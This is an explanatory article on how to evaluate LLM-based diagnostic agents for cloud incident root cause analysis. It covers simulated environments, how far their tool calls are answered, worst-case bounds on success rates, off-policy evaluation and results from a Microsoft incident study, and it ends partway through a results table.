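# Evaluating diagnostic LLM agents when no simulated environment covers every plausible investigation

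## What a diagnostic agent does, and why its test world is hard to build

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. A diagnostic agent does this to find the cause of a fault. Most of its actions are requests for evidence, such as a log search, a database query or a look through earlier cases, and its last action is to state what went wrong. A tool call is one such request to an outside service, including its arguments (which database, which hours, which search words). A trajectory is the full sequence of tool calls and results in one run.

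Companies that run large online services are interested in diagnostic agents because diagnosis takes up much of their engineers' time. Medical diagnosis has the same structure, since a doctor chooses which tests to order and two competent doctors may start with different ones. To test a diagnostic agent, an evaluator needs an environment that returns a result for each tool call. This environment is hard to build because nobody can list the agent's tool calls in advance.

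### Root cause analysis and the on-call engineer

A cloud service is software that a company runs on its own machines for customers elsewhere. When the service breaks, the company opens an incident, and the on-call engineer, the person responsible for the service at that hour, has to diagnose and fix it. Customers or monitoring software usually notice the problem, but people do most of the later work by hand. Root cause analysis (RCA) means finding the fault that caused the symptoms. *Exploring LLM-based Agents for Root Cause Analysis* (Roy, Bansal and colleagues, 2024), a study carried out largely at Microsoft, describes RCA as one of the slowest parts of the job. Even a veteran software engineer may need several years on a team to learn to do it well for that team's services.

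One incident from their paper shows why. A customer stopped a stream analytics job, which processes data as it arrives, and then got errors when sending data into a database. One message read "Specified blob does not exist", a blob being a file-like object in cloud storage. Another concerned the format of a connection string, the line of text that tells a program how to reach a database. The incident report listed these symptoms but no cause. Someone could have deleted the blob, a program could have been looking in the wrong place, or the storage service could have failed. The engineers resolved the incident by reading logs from the affected service and working out the sequence of events that had led to the error. The report did not include those logs, so an engineer had to know that they existed, how to get them and what to look for.

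Some earlier automated systems read only the incident's title and description. Others ran data-collection procedures that engineers had written beforehand for each type of incident. An agent can instead decide what to fetch next during the investigation.

### The ReAct loop

Roy and colleagues built their agent on ReAct, a method for combining reasoning with action that Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). In each pass through the loop, the model writes a thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, then issues an action and receives an observation from the environment.

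In ReAct's notation, the agent at step t has a context c_t, which contains all its observations and actions so far. It picks its next action with a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives a probability to each possible action. ReAct enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all pieces of text. An action from L, called a thought, does not change the environment and returns no observation. The program adds the thought to the context, where it can guide later steps. The program sends an action from A to the environment and adds the result to the context.

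In the blob incident, the agent might start by considering whether the stopped job and the missing blob are connected. It would request the service's logs for the hours around the stop, and the environment would return some lines. If these showed a deletion, the agent might next ask which process was responsible, and if they showed nothing unusual, it might check the connection string. Another run could just as reasonably start with the connection string. Roy and colleagues gave their agent a fixed set of tools and at most 20 rounds of this loop.

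How much the written thoughts contribute is open to dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed ReAct's success in household games to the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the test task, rather than to the thoughts. Either way, such an agent cannot get past its first tool call until the environment returns a response.

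### Three environments that return a result for every action

Roy and colleagues name WebShop, ALFWorld and WebArena as examples of the kind of simulated environment that RCA lacked. These environments test agents on tasks other than diagnosis, and they can respond to sequences of actions that their designers didn't anticipate.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent sees one of four types of page: search, results, product or further details. It can type any query on the search page and press one of the buttons shown on the others. Each button leads to a page by a fixed rule. A query goes to a search engine, which ranks the stored product texts by the words they share with the query and always produces the same ranking for the same query. Because the program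 computes this list from the catalogue, it can return products even for a query that no designer foresaw.

The episode ends when the agent buys something, and the program then calculates a reward between 0 and 1:

r = r_type × (attributes matched + options matched + price condition) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The price condition counts as 1 if the product is within the stated limit and 0 otherwise. The factor r_type lowers the reward when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain and have puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. It has two hidden attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the colour) and the price, so the denominator is 4. If the agent buys sneakers that meet every condition except the colour, it gets 3/4. The agent succeeds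 only if its reward is exactly 1, which it can get with a product other than the one the instruction's writer had in mind.

ALFWorld is a set of text-based household games. The agent moves between places such as cabinets and countertops, opens them, picks things up, and heats, cools or cleans them to meet a goal such as putting a hot potato on the countertop. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes each room in PDDL, a formal language for stating what each action requires and what it changes. When the agent issues a command, the program applies these rules, updates the state of the room and fills in a template to produce a sentence, such as a list of the objects now in view. If the command fails or changes nothing, the program returns "Nothing happens". To decide whether the agent has succeeded, the program checks the state of the room against the goal, so the order in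 which the agent opened the cabinets doesn't matter.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is more realistic because it uses working websites hosted on the researchers' own machines: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a management system for an online store, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. The agent can click, type, scroll, switch tabs and open addresses. The site's own software processes each action and produces the next page, and a script can return everything to the same starting state. The benchmark has 812 tasks. When a task asks a question, a scoring program compares the agent's answer with a reference, either by matching text or by asking a language model whether the two mean the same. When a task changes something, the program inspects the site. For example, if the agent had to ask in the New York forum whether one needs a car there, the program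 finds the newest post and checks where it was posted and what it says. Some tasks have no solution, and for these the agent should report that it found none.

All three have a transition function, which Yao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues write as T: S × A → S. For every state in S and every action in A that the state allows, T gives the next state. The designers supplied a catalogue, a set of rules or a working site, and the program derives each result from it. An agent can therefore take a detour, go back and try something else, and the environment keeps responding. Grading depends mainly on what the agent achieved, so an unusual route is not itself penalised. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with older web tests, in which an agent could visit only the pages saved during data collection, and with grading that compares the agent's actions with a reference sequence and so marks down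 valid alternatives.

Even so, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), an audit of five benchmarks, found that 21.7% of the WebArena failure verdicts it examined were for acceptable behaviour. Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) note in *WebArena-Pro* that WebArena also keeps its state between tasks, so a change an agent makes in one task can spoil a later one. Their successor benchmark resets every site before each task.

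### From early scores to 2026

Agents did poorly in these environments at first. In 2022 the best WebShop model completed 29% of tasks, compared with 59% for human experts, and ReAct later completed 40%. BUTLER, the original ALFWorld agent, completed 37% of the 134 games set in unfamiliar rooms, and ReAct completed 71% with its best prompt. The WebArena paper's best agent used GPT-4 and completed 14.41% of tasks, compared with 78.24% for the computer science students who tried a sample of them.

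Those figures are out of date. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% on the full WebArena set and 80.4% on the subset that people had also attempted, just above the human score. Three annotators checked every automatic verdict by hand, which matters because *WebChoreArena* (2025) estimated that errors in the tasks and the checker limit WebArena scores to around 80%. The top score on Steel.dev's leaderboard in October 2026 was 74.3%, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) gives 73.9% on WebArena-Verified, an audited version of the same 812 tasks. Much of the remaining gap to a perfect score on the original benchmark may therefore come from errors in the benchmark. On the newer WebArena-Pro, which has 20 sites and includes tasks with audio and video, the best agents complete only 62.3%.

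*SAPO* (2026), a paper on training agents by trial and error, reports that a small model of 1.5 billion parameters fully satisfies 65.0% of WebShop instructions after such training. This is higher than human experts scored in 2022, but the results may not be directly comparable because some recent work uses a much smaller shop. *CORD* (2026), for example, draws its goals from a catalogue of 1,000 products.

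*Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) reports a score of 98.7% on ALFWorld, which is close to the ceiling. The benchmark also requires less than it seemed to. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) wrote a script that visits cabinets, shelves and other places in a fixed order, based on where each type of object usually lay in the training games. At each stop the script checks only whether the object is there. It solved all 134 games. A trained model that solves 91.8% of the games still solved 74.6% when they blanked out every observation it received. The model also receives a list of permitted actions, and an entry such as "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" shows where the bowl is.

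This should concern anyone testing diagnosis, because a score can show little about whether the agent read the evidence, even when the environment responds to every action and its program checks the outcome correctly. That would be a serious gap for an agent whose whole job is to read evidence.

### Three obstacles in diagnosis

In March 2024 Roy and colleagues wrote that no comparable environment existed for RCA, and they gave three reasons.

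On-call engineers do not have to record every diagnostic step, so someone turning a past incident into a test cannot tell from the record which services the engineers consulted. The discussion attached to an incident preserves part of this, but often only the result of a step, mixed in with acknowledgements and status updates. For the blob incident, we know that service logs settled the matter, but a test builder would also need the exact queries, the hours they covered and the places where the engineers looked and found nothing. WebShop needed no such reconstruction, because its designers had the whole catalogue and paid crowd workers to write each instruction for a product already in it.

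Teams also use very different diagnostic services. Many of these require a specialised query language, and users must already know which database to query. One simulated shop resembles many real shops fairly well, but an evaluator who simulates one team's logging and monitoring tools may learn little about another team, whose evidence is stored in other systems under other names. Evaluators would have to rebuild much of the simulation for each team.

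The most fundamental obstacle is that an environment has to support a reasonably large share of the plausible trajectories as well as the best one, so saving only the data that solved the case is not enough. In the blob incident, a sensible agent might first check the database's settings, look for recent changes to the storage account or search for earlier incidents with the same message. If the builder had kept only the decisive log lines, the environment would have no data for any of these checks.

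Most diagnostic calls only read data, so for a past incident, a log search should return the same lines whether it is the agent's second call or its fifth. The builder therefore needs a result for each plausible call, but not for every possible order of calls. But the list of calls keeps growing, because agents use details from one result to write the next query. For example, a log line may contain a session number, which the agent then looks up in another service. Two agents looking for the same fact may also choose different time windows or filters.

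A test environment can accept any free-text query if it holds everything a query could reach, as WebShop does. For a cloud incident, it would need to hold the state of a large production system around the time of the failure. Much of that state is confidential, and most of it is gone by the time anyone wants to build a test. Running a fresh copy of the software, as WebArena does, avoids the need for those records, but the copy starts out healthy, so someone has to break it in a way that resembles real failures.

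Roy and colleagues settled for a small case study with one engineering team and a restricted test without specialised tools, which they treat as a lower bound on what the agent can do. Researchers have since built partial environments for diagnosis. The evidence now comes from written incident reports, recorded system data and stored tool responses, results that a language model makes up on request, live test systems with injected faults, small case studies with practitioners, and records of agents in daily use.

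## What a score means when some tool calls have no answer

An agent in one of these partial environments will sooner or later make a call for which the environment has no result. The environment still has to return something, perhaps an error message or an empty list, and the agent continues based on that response. Its score then depends partly on which results the evaluator happened to save.

### Coverage of calls and of runs

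Let A be the set of all tool calls an agent could make, where calls with different arguments count as different calls. The agent's history before step t, h_t = (a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), lists its calls so far and their results. An environment covers the pair (h, a) if, after history h, it answers call a with a result that the real system could have given at that point. The environment's coverage is the set of all pairs it covers. A result can be an empty list if the real service logged nothing in the hours the agent asked about.

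A run stays within coverage only if the environment covers every call in it. If each call independently has a 95% chance of a faithful answer, a run of five calls stays within coverage 77% of the time (0.95⁵), and a run of 20 calls, the limit Roy and colleagues set for their agent, does so 36% of the time. After the first unfaithful answer, even the covered calls are less informative, because the agent might not have made them in real work.

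The share of covered runs also depends on the agent. An environment that has results for every tool call one agent makes may have results for only half the calls a more inventive agent makes.

### A table of answers or a tree of histories

When the agent only reads from a system whose state stays frozen, each result depends only on the call, o = f(a), so a table with one result per call covers every possible sequence of calls, however many there are. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses such tables to test agents on faults in two cloud applications. For the smaller application, each case has on average 599 results, which the researchers saved from the running system after introducing a fault. With 599 results, an agent that makes five calls, with repeats allowed, has 599⁵ ≈ 7.7 × 10¹³ possible sequences. For the larger application, with 1,708 results per case, the number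 is about 1.5 × 10¹⁶.

Some diagnostic steps change the system. *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a diagnostic agent in use at Meta, gives the example of engineers testing a hypothesis by undoing a recent software change to see whether the service recovers. If it doesn't, they have evidence that the change was not the only cause. A log search may return something different after such a step, so the evaluator needs a result for each call after each possible sequence of earlier steps.

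These results form a tree. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) describes the trajectory tree, a version that Kearns and colleagues introduced in 1999. At each node, a program draws one possible next state for every action, so the tree has size |A|^H for |A| actions and H steps. An evaluator can run any agent through the tree, no matter how its choices depend on earlier results, and average over several trees to allow for chance. But with 599 possible calls at each of five steps, the tree has 7.7 × 10¹³ branches, each needing its own result.

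Some systems need more than one table but not the full tree. If the system changes by itself and the agent's actions don't affect it, one table for each minute is enough. If the agent can change the system in three ways, and the resulting state depends only on which of them it has used, there are eight possible states and the evaluator needs eight tables. The full tree is necessary only when the whole order of events matters.

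Medical tests divide in the same way. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*, study how to evaluate programs that choose medical tests. Their "no direct effect" assumption is that a test leaves the patient's condition unchanged. This is reasonable for a blood test, but coronography, an invasive way of imaging the heart's arteries, can cause bleeding or infection, which may change later test results.

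### Why query languages break the table

A table is useful only if the agent's requests match its entries. The tools in Cloud-OpsBench take a few structured arguments, such as the name of a service. Before looking up a request, the program converts the request's main arguments to a standard form so that equivalent requests lead to the same entry.

Many real diagnostic services accept a query language instead. In a log search covering one day, the time window alone allows 1,037,520 pairs of start and end times, because the day has 1,441 minute marks, counting midnight at both ends. Search words, filters and groupings make the number of possible queries unlimited. Converting queries to a standard form also no longer helps much, because two queries can look quite different and return the same lines, while changing one character can produce a different result.

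An evaluator can avoid the matching problem by saving the underlying data and running each query on it, as WebShop does, but a search of a log that nobody exported still has no answer.

### Worst-case bounds on the true success rate

Suppose an agent makes 100 runs. It stays within coverage in 70 of them and gives the right diagnosis in 50 of those 70. Nobody knows how the other 30 would have ended with faithful answers, so the agent's true success rate could be anywhere from 50%, if all 30 had failed, to 80%, if all had succeeded.

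To write this generally, let Y = 1 if the agent would succeed with faithful answers throughout, and let Z = 1 if the run stays within coverage. Then

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) · P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) · P(Z = 0)

The test reveals everything on the right except P(Y = 1 | Z = 0), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

P(Y = 1, Z = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1, Z = 1) + P(Z = 0)

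The width of the range is P(Z = 0), the share of runs that leave coverage.

Manski (1988) derived this bound for studies with missing outcomes in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*. In his example, interviewers surveyed homeless people in Minneapolis and tried to find them again six months later. They found 64 of the 106 men, and 21 of these had a home. The share of all the men who had a home was between 21/106 (20%), if none of the 42 missing men had one, and 63/106 (59%), if all of them did. The interviewers found 14 of the 31 women, 3 of whom had a home, which gives a range of 10% to 65%.

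Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not a single value. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that more data of the same kind do not remove this uncertainty. With 100 runs, chance alone could move either end of the range by up to about ten percentage points. With 10,000 runs, that error shrinks to about one point, but the range still goes from roughly 50% to 80% because the additional runs include the same kinds of unanswered tool calls.

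The bound also works for partial credit, as long as the grade has a minimum and a maximum. Time to diagnosis has no maximum, so an evaluator can't use the data to put an upper bound on the average time. They can still bound the share of runs that reach a diagnosis within 20 minutes, because each run counts as either 0 or 1.

Some of the 30 uncovered runs may have ended with the right diagnosis anyway. The worst-case bound still counts these runs as failures, because a faithful answer could have led the agent to a different diagnosis. An evaluator could count them as successes by assuming that faithful answers never turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one. I would be cautious about that assumption, since Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes misread genuine evidence.

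### Two agents whose order stays open

A second agent also makes 100 runs. It stays within coverage in 90 and gives the right diagnosis in 55 of those, so its true success rate lies between 55% and 65%. The first agent's range, 50% to 80%, contains this one, so the test cannot show which agent is better. The first agent's success rate could be anywhere from 15 points lower than the second's (50 − 65) to 25 points higher (80 − 55).

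Two common ways of reporting a single score would hide this, and they rank the agents in opposite orders. If the evaluator drops the uncovered runs, the first agent scores 71% (50/70) and the second scores 61% (55/90). If the evaluator counts those runs as failures, the first scores 50% and the second scores 55%.

The ranges also show where more work would help. If more than 15 of the first agent's 30 uncovered runs would have succeeded, the first agent is better whatever happened in the second agent's 10. If fewer than 5 would have succeeded, the first agent is worse. An evaluator could therefore look up the first missing answer in each of those 30 runs, add it to the environment and let the agent continue. This may settle the ranking with far less work than building a complete environment.

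### Assumptions that narrow the range

Dropping the uncovered runs means assuming they would have succeeded as often as the others. Statisticians call this kind of assumption "missing at random", and Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. In diagnosis, it could fail in either direction. An agent that is on the wrong track may make odd calls whose answers nobody saved, in which case 71% is too high. But an agent may also make an uncovered call because it has found a promising lead that the evaluator missed, and then 71% may be too low.

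Critics usually complain that worst-case bounds are too wide to be useful. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them for surveys with missing data and gave them up for this reason. Manski replies that researchers should accept a wide range when the data support nothing narrower. They can add assumptions to narrow it, but stronger assumptions make the conclusions less credible.

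One such assumption is that several groups share the same true rate, which allows their ranges to be combined. In Manski's example, the data on three clinicians put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. An evaluator could combine ranges from several engineering teams' tests in the same way, but only if the agent's true success rate were equal across the teams. That is hard to believe, because their tools and data differ.

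### Learning from past investigations

Sometimes the evaluator has no environment, only records of what engineers did in past incidents and how each investigation ended. Off-policy evaluation uses records of one policy's decisions to estimate how well another policy would do. The usual method gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy takes more often. For n records with situation x_i, action y_i and reward r_i, the estimate is

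(1/n) Σ [π(y_i | x_i) / π₀(y_i | x_i)] · r_i

where π₀ is the policy that produced the records and π is the one under evaluation.

Suppose that in one type of incident, engineers open the service log first 80% of the time and succeed in 60% of those cases. They open the database settings first the other 20% of the time and succeed in 40% of those cases. An agent opens the log first 40% of the time and the settings first 30% of the time. In the other 30%, it starts by searching earlier incidents, which no engineer did. Records that start with the log get a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and those that start with the settings get a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. On average, the estimate of the agent's success rate is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.36. Searching earlier incidents first adds nothing to this estimate because there are no records of it to weight.

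The method therefore requires overlap, also known as positivity or full support. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, define it as π₀(y | x) > 0 wherever π(y | x) > 0. They prove that without it, the estimate is too low on average by the expected reward from the unlogged actions. In the example, the true success rate is 0.36 + 0.3s, where s is the unknown success rate after a search of earlier incidents. The true rate is therefore between 36% and 66%, while the estimate is 36%.

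That happens only because a failure scores 0. If the evaluator scored a success as 0 and a failure as −1, the same method would treat every unlogged action as a success. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, where a learning program can choose a policy worth −0.7 over one worth −0.1, even with unlimited data, if the worse policy takes unlogged actions at least 60% of the time.

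They consider three remedies: forbidding the unlogged actions, estimating the missing rewards, and choosing only among policies that seldom take such actions. The third worked particularly well in their experiments, but it is a way to train a new policy, and an evaluator cannot replace the agent being tested with one that stays closer to the records. Forbidding the actions also changes the agent, so the score measures its performance under those restrictions.

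Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, keep the agent as it is and report a range. They split its value into a part that the records identify and a part from situations in which the recorded policy never took the action. If rewards have a minimum and a maximum, the second part gets a worst-case bound like Manski's. They obtain a narrower range by assuming that similar situations have similar expected outcomes:

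|μ(x₁) − μ(x₂)| ≤ L · d(x₁, x₂)

Here μ(x) is the expected outcome of the action in situation x, d measures how far apart two situations are, and L limits how fast the outcome can change with distance. If an action succeeds 70% of the time in one type of incident, and another type lies at distance 0.2, then with L = 0.5 its success rate there is between 60% and 80%. This bound helps when engineers have taken the action in similar incidents, but not when nobody has ever taken it. Someone also has to decide what makes two incidents similar.

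Long investigations make the problem worse because the weights multiply. If an agent takes each of five steps with probability 0.5 and the engineers took each with probability 0.1, a single matching record gets a weight of 5⁵ = 3,125. Worst-case bounds also become very wide. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) gives a version of Manski's bound for a fixed sequence of actions. This version uses the recorded outcome for records that follow the sequence and the worst or best possible value for the rest. If 2 of 100 past investigations followed the sequence, the range is 98 points wide.

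Read-only calls make this much easier, because a saved result stays valid when the agent asks for it in a different order. Von Kleist and colleagues use the "no direct effect" assumption in this way to let a program try out tests on a past patient's record, blocking only those that the doctors never ordered. Without a correction, blocking biases the score by changing what the program does, so they adjust for it statistically. In *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Static Feature Settings* (2023), the same researchers extend the method to results that stay constant over time, where the order of the original tests need not be known. The correction still needs some overlap, and it can fail if doctors chose tests for reasons missing from the record, a weakness that incident records share.

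### When a missing answer looks like a healthy system

A gap in coverage can also mislead the agent during the run. Ghosh and colleagues sort the outcomes of tool calls into four types according to what the agent may infer from them. The last column gives an example of each type, using the missing blob.

| Outcome | What the agent may infer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A possible observation, after a check of its source and scope | The log records a deletion |
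| Valid empty result | Possible evidence against a hypothesis, but only for the scope of the search | The log for those hours contains no deletion |
| Invalid or denied request | Nothing about the fault | The agent has no permission to read the log |
| Timeout or failure | Nothing about the fault | The log service does not respond in time |

When a simulated environment doesn't cover a tool call, it may return an empty list that looks just like a valid empty result. Cloud-OpsBench returns either an error or an empty result for such calls, depending on the tool. An error leaves the agent without some information, but a false empty result gives it evidence the real system would not have provided.

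Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that someone deleted the blob, and that the log would show a deletion 90% of the time if there had been one. After a valid empty result, the probability should fall to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or about 9%. If the result is empty only because the evaluator never saved that part of the log, the probability should stay at 50%. If someone did delete the blob, an agent that cannot tell these two cases apart will probably drop the right explanation, even though its reasoning is sound. If nobody did, the missing data could help the agent by leading it to drop a wrong explanation, so the score can be too low or too high.

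Telling agents to ignore empty results would not solve this, because some empty results are decisive. Wang and colleagues describe agents that overlooked an empty list of the addresses where a service could be reached, which was itself a sign of the fault. They also saw the opposite mistake, in which an agent tested a connection on the wrong port and took the resulting failure for a fault in the system.

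A safer design returns a distinct message when the environment has no answer and records the call, so that the evaluator can count the run as uncovered. But if the evaluator saved mainly the data that solved the case, an agent can infer from several of these messages where the useful evidence is. The evaluator therefore also needs to save plenty of results that don't help solve the case.

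## Tests on written incident reports with few tools

Evaluators can answer every tool call faithfully if they give the agent only tools whose data they hold in full. Roy and colleagues did this in their restricted test, where the agent had written incident reports but no access to any engineering team's own logs or databases. The agent therefore could not collect the evidence that engineers had used to find the cause. Roy and colleagues treat the resulting score as a lower bound, but whether it is one depends on how extra tools affect an agent, which later researchers have measured.

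### The incidents, the tools and the baselines

Roy and colleagues collected 107,000 incidents from Microsoft's internal records for January 2020 to September 2021. They used 102,000 as a library of past cases and drew 500 test incidents at random from another 3,000. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, shortened the descriptions and the recorded root causes. The agent ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, which could read about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Both models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

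The agent had two tools, both of which work for any team's incidents. One answered questions about the full text of the incident report, which sometimes contained log excerpts that the summary had left out. The other searched the library and returned three past incidents per query. The search had two versions. In one, the program added the new incident's title and description to the agent's query and returned the reports it found. In the other, the agent wrote its own query and then asked a second language model questions about the results.

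The prompt contained no worked examples. Roy and colleagues had planned to include some but found it very hard to write reasoning that led from a title and description to the right cause, an early sign of how little information the reports contained.

The agent was compared with three simpler methods that used the same library but could not choose between tools. The retrieval baseline gave GPT-4 up to ten similar past incidents with their causes and asked for the cause of the new one. The chain-of-thought baseline did the same but told the model to think step by step. The third method searched the library again after each step of reasoning, using that step as the query.

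The task came from *Recommending Root-Cause and Mitigation Steps for Cloud Incidents using Large Language Models* (2023), in which researchers fine-tuned models on incident data and had them predict the cause of an incident from its title and description. Roy and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning because a company would have to repeat it whenever the model or the services changed.

### Why text similarity misleads

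Roy and colleagues first scored the predictions against the root causes that engineers had recorded, using four measures of text similarity. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between. METEOR also matches words, but with more sophisticated text processing. BERTScore compares the words by meaning, using numerical representations from the language model BERT. The first three scores below range from 0 to 100, and BERTScore has a maximum of 1.

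| Method | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, ten past incidents | 5.97 | 20.30 | 24.11 | 0.866 |
| Chain of thought | 6.31 | 19.91 | 22.02 | 0.865 |
| Repeated retrieval (keyword search) | 4.61 | 17.56 | 19.94 | 0.860 |
| ReAct agent (keyword search) | 5.59 | 17.43 | 18.72 | 0.857 |

The agent looks slightly worse than the two best baselines, but these scores are a poor guide to correctness. Suppose the recorded cause is "the scheduled cleanup job deleted the missing blob". ROUGE-L recall measures the share of these words that a prediction reproduces in the same order. A prediction that wrongly blames "the scheduled backup job" but is otherwise identical reproduces seven of the eight words, so it scores 88%. The prediction "automatic housekeeping removed the file" names the right cause but shares only the word "the", so it scores 13%.

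A model can also raise its score by repeating the incident report or giving a generic answer, such as a temporary network problem. The retrieval baseline's METEOR score rose from 21.62 with three past incidents to 24.11 with ten, while its BERTScore rose only from 0.863 to 0.866. Roy and colleagues think the extra reports mostly supplied more of the company's technical vocabulary. They warn that people would probably not notice differences of a point or less on the word-matching scores.

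Researchers knew about these weaknesses long before they tested diagnostic agents. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such measures, notes that word-matching scores have tended not to agree closely with human judgement since they were introduced. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing and mitigating cloud incidents, still uses both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but warns that a prediction can score highly while naming the wrong cause.

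### What two readers found in 97 cases

Two of the researchers therefore read a sample of predictions from three of the methods and compared each with the recorded cause. They planned to label 100 cases and reported results for 97. A factual error here means an invented detail, such as a restart of the affected machines that never happened.

| Outcome | Retrieval | Chain of thought | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
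| Right cause, no factual errors | 28 | 37 | 34 |
| Right cause, with unrelated factual errors | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, with factual errors | 29 | 11 | 4 |
| Declined for lack of evidence | 11 | 19 | 39 |
| Wrong for another or unknown reason | 19 | 29 | 20 |

ReAct found the right cause in 34 cases, and each baseline found it in 38. This difference could easily be due to chance. Chain of thought solved eight cases that ReAct missed, and ReAct solved four that chain of thought missed. If each of those 12 cases had been equally likely to be solved by either method, a split at least this uneven would occur about 39% of the time.

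The difference is much larger for factual errors, which appeared in 4% of ReAct's predictions, 12% of those from chain of thought and 40% of those from the retrieval baseline. An on-call engineer may spend an hour following up an invented detail. In the four cases that only ReAct solved, it identified a past incident with similar wording as a different problem, while both baselines relied on that incident.

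ReAct made fewer factual errors partly because it declined to answer so often. It named a cause in 58 cases and was right in 59% of them. Chain of thought named one in 78 cases and was right in 49%, while the retrieval baseline named one in 86 and was right in 44%. An engineer may well prefer the agent with the fewest wrong answers, even if it answers less often. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this tradeoff, because "not enough evidence" and a wrong cause both count as failures.

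The agent also read less than its competitors. Across the 500 test incidents, it searched the library about twice per incident and found four different past cases on average, compared with the baseline's ten. The search tool kept no record of what it had already returned, so a second query often brought back the same reports. The title and description also contained few details that the agent could use to write a new query.

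### Engineers' comments on past incidents

Roy and colleagues expected the discussion threads on past incidents to show the agent how people investigate, so they attached the threads to the reports that each search returned. They did this after the search, so the threads could not affect which incidents it found.

Adding the comments had a small and inconsistent effect. The retrieval baseline's BLEU score rose from 5.97 to 6.65, but its METEOR score fell from 24.11 to 23.81. Chain of thought scored slightly lower on every word-matching metric. One version of ReAct gained 0.8 points on METEOR, and BERTScore changed by at most 0.004 for any method. The researchers also read 20 predictions made with and without the comments and saw no meaningful difference in content. They did not repeat the full hand-labelling, so they could have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

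They suggest several reasons. The threads often contain only routine messages and the results of checks that the agent could not repeat. For example, an engineer might have commented on an earlier missing blob that the storage log showed a deletion, but the agent cannot open the log for the new incident to check for one. A comment may also link a cause to a symptom that is missing from the new report because engineers would have to run a test to reveal it.

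### Three meanings of "lower bound"

Roy and colleagues write that the restricted test "establishes a lower bound" for the agents' performance. They later call it a lower bound "when specialized tools are unavailable", which could simply mean the score without those tools. It could also mean that the agents would do at least as well with more tools, with a better set-up or on more incidents, and each of these claims needs a different argument.

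**Fewer tools.** Let V(π, T) be the success rate of agent π with the set of tools T. Let R be the two general tools and F a larger set that contains them along with a team's own services. For the best possible agent,

max_π V(π, F) ≥ max_π V(π, R)

because an agent that has F can ignore the extra tools and behave as if it had only R. An experiment tests one particular agent, though, and that agent may not know when to ignore a tool. For this agent, the change is

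V(π, F) − V(π, R) = P(wrong with R, right with F) − P(right with R, wrong with F)

An agent's score with the restricted toolset R is a lower bound on its score with the full toolset F if F contains every tool in R and the extra tools fix at least as many cases as they spoil. In their later case study with a Microsoft team, Roy and colleagues replaced the two general tools with specialised ones, so the first condition fails and even the best possible agent could score lower with the new tools.

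**An imperfect set-up.** A better prompt or a newer model might score higher with the same two tools, since ten of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors and it sometimes lost track of the required format in long runs. Apart from chance, any measured score is a lower bound on the best score possible with those tools, because one set-up has already reached it. But it doesn't guarantee that a particular agent will do as well after a company connects the agent to its logs.

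ReAct found the right cause in 34 of 97 randomly sampled incidents, or 35%. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate over all similar incidents is about 26% to 45%. Labelling more incidents would narrow this interval but wouldn't show how the agent would perform with other tools.

### When extra resources lower the score

Cloud-OpsBench, the benchmark of saved tool responses, provides one test of whether extra guidance can make diagnosis worse. Wang and colleagues gave three models two kinds of guidance drawn from successful GPT-5 investigations of other cases. One was a set of worked examples, consisting of three past investigations with similar symptoms, and the other was a written procedure with general instructions for a category of fault. Each agent faced the same test cases with no guidance, with the examples and with the procedures. The cases came from OnlineBoutique, a demonstration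 shop, and TrainTicket, a larger booking system. An agent's score is the share of cases in which it named both the right component and the right type of fault.

| Model and system | No guidance | Worked examples | Written procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, OnlineBoutique | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, TrainTicket | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, OnlineBoutique | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
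| Gemini-2.5-Flash, TrainTicket | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
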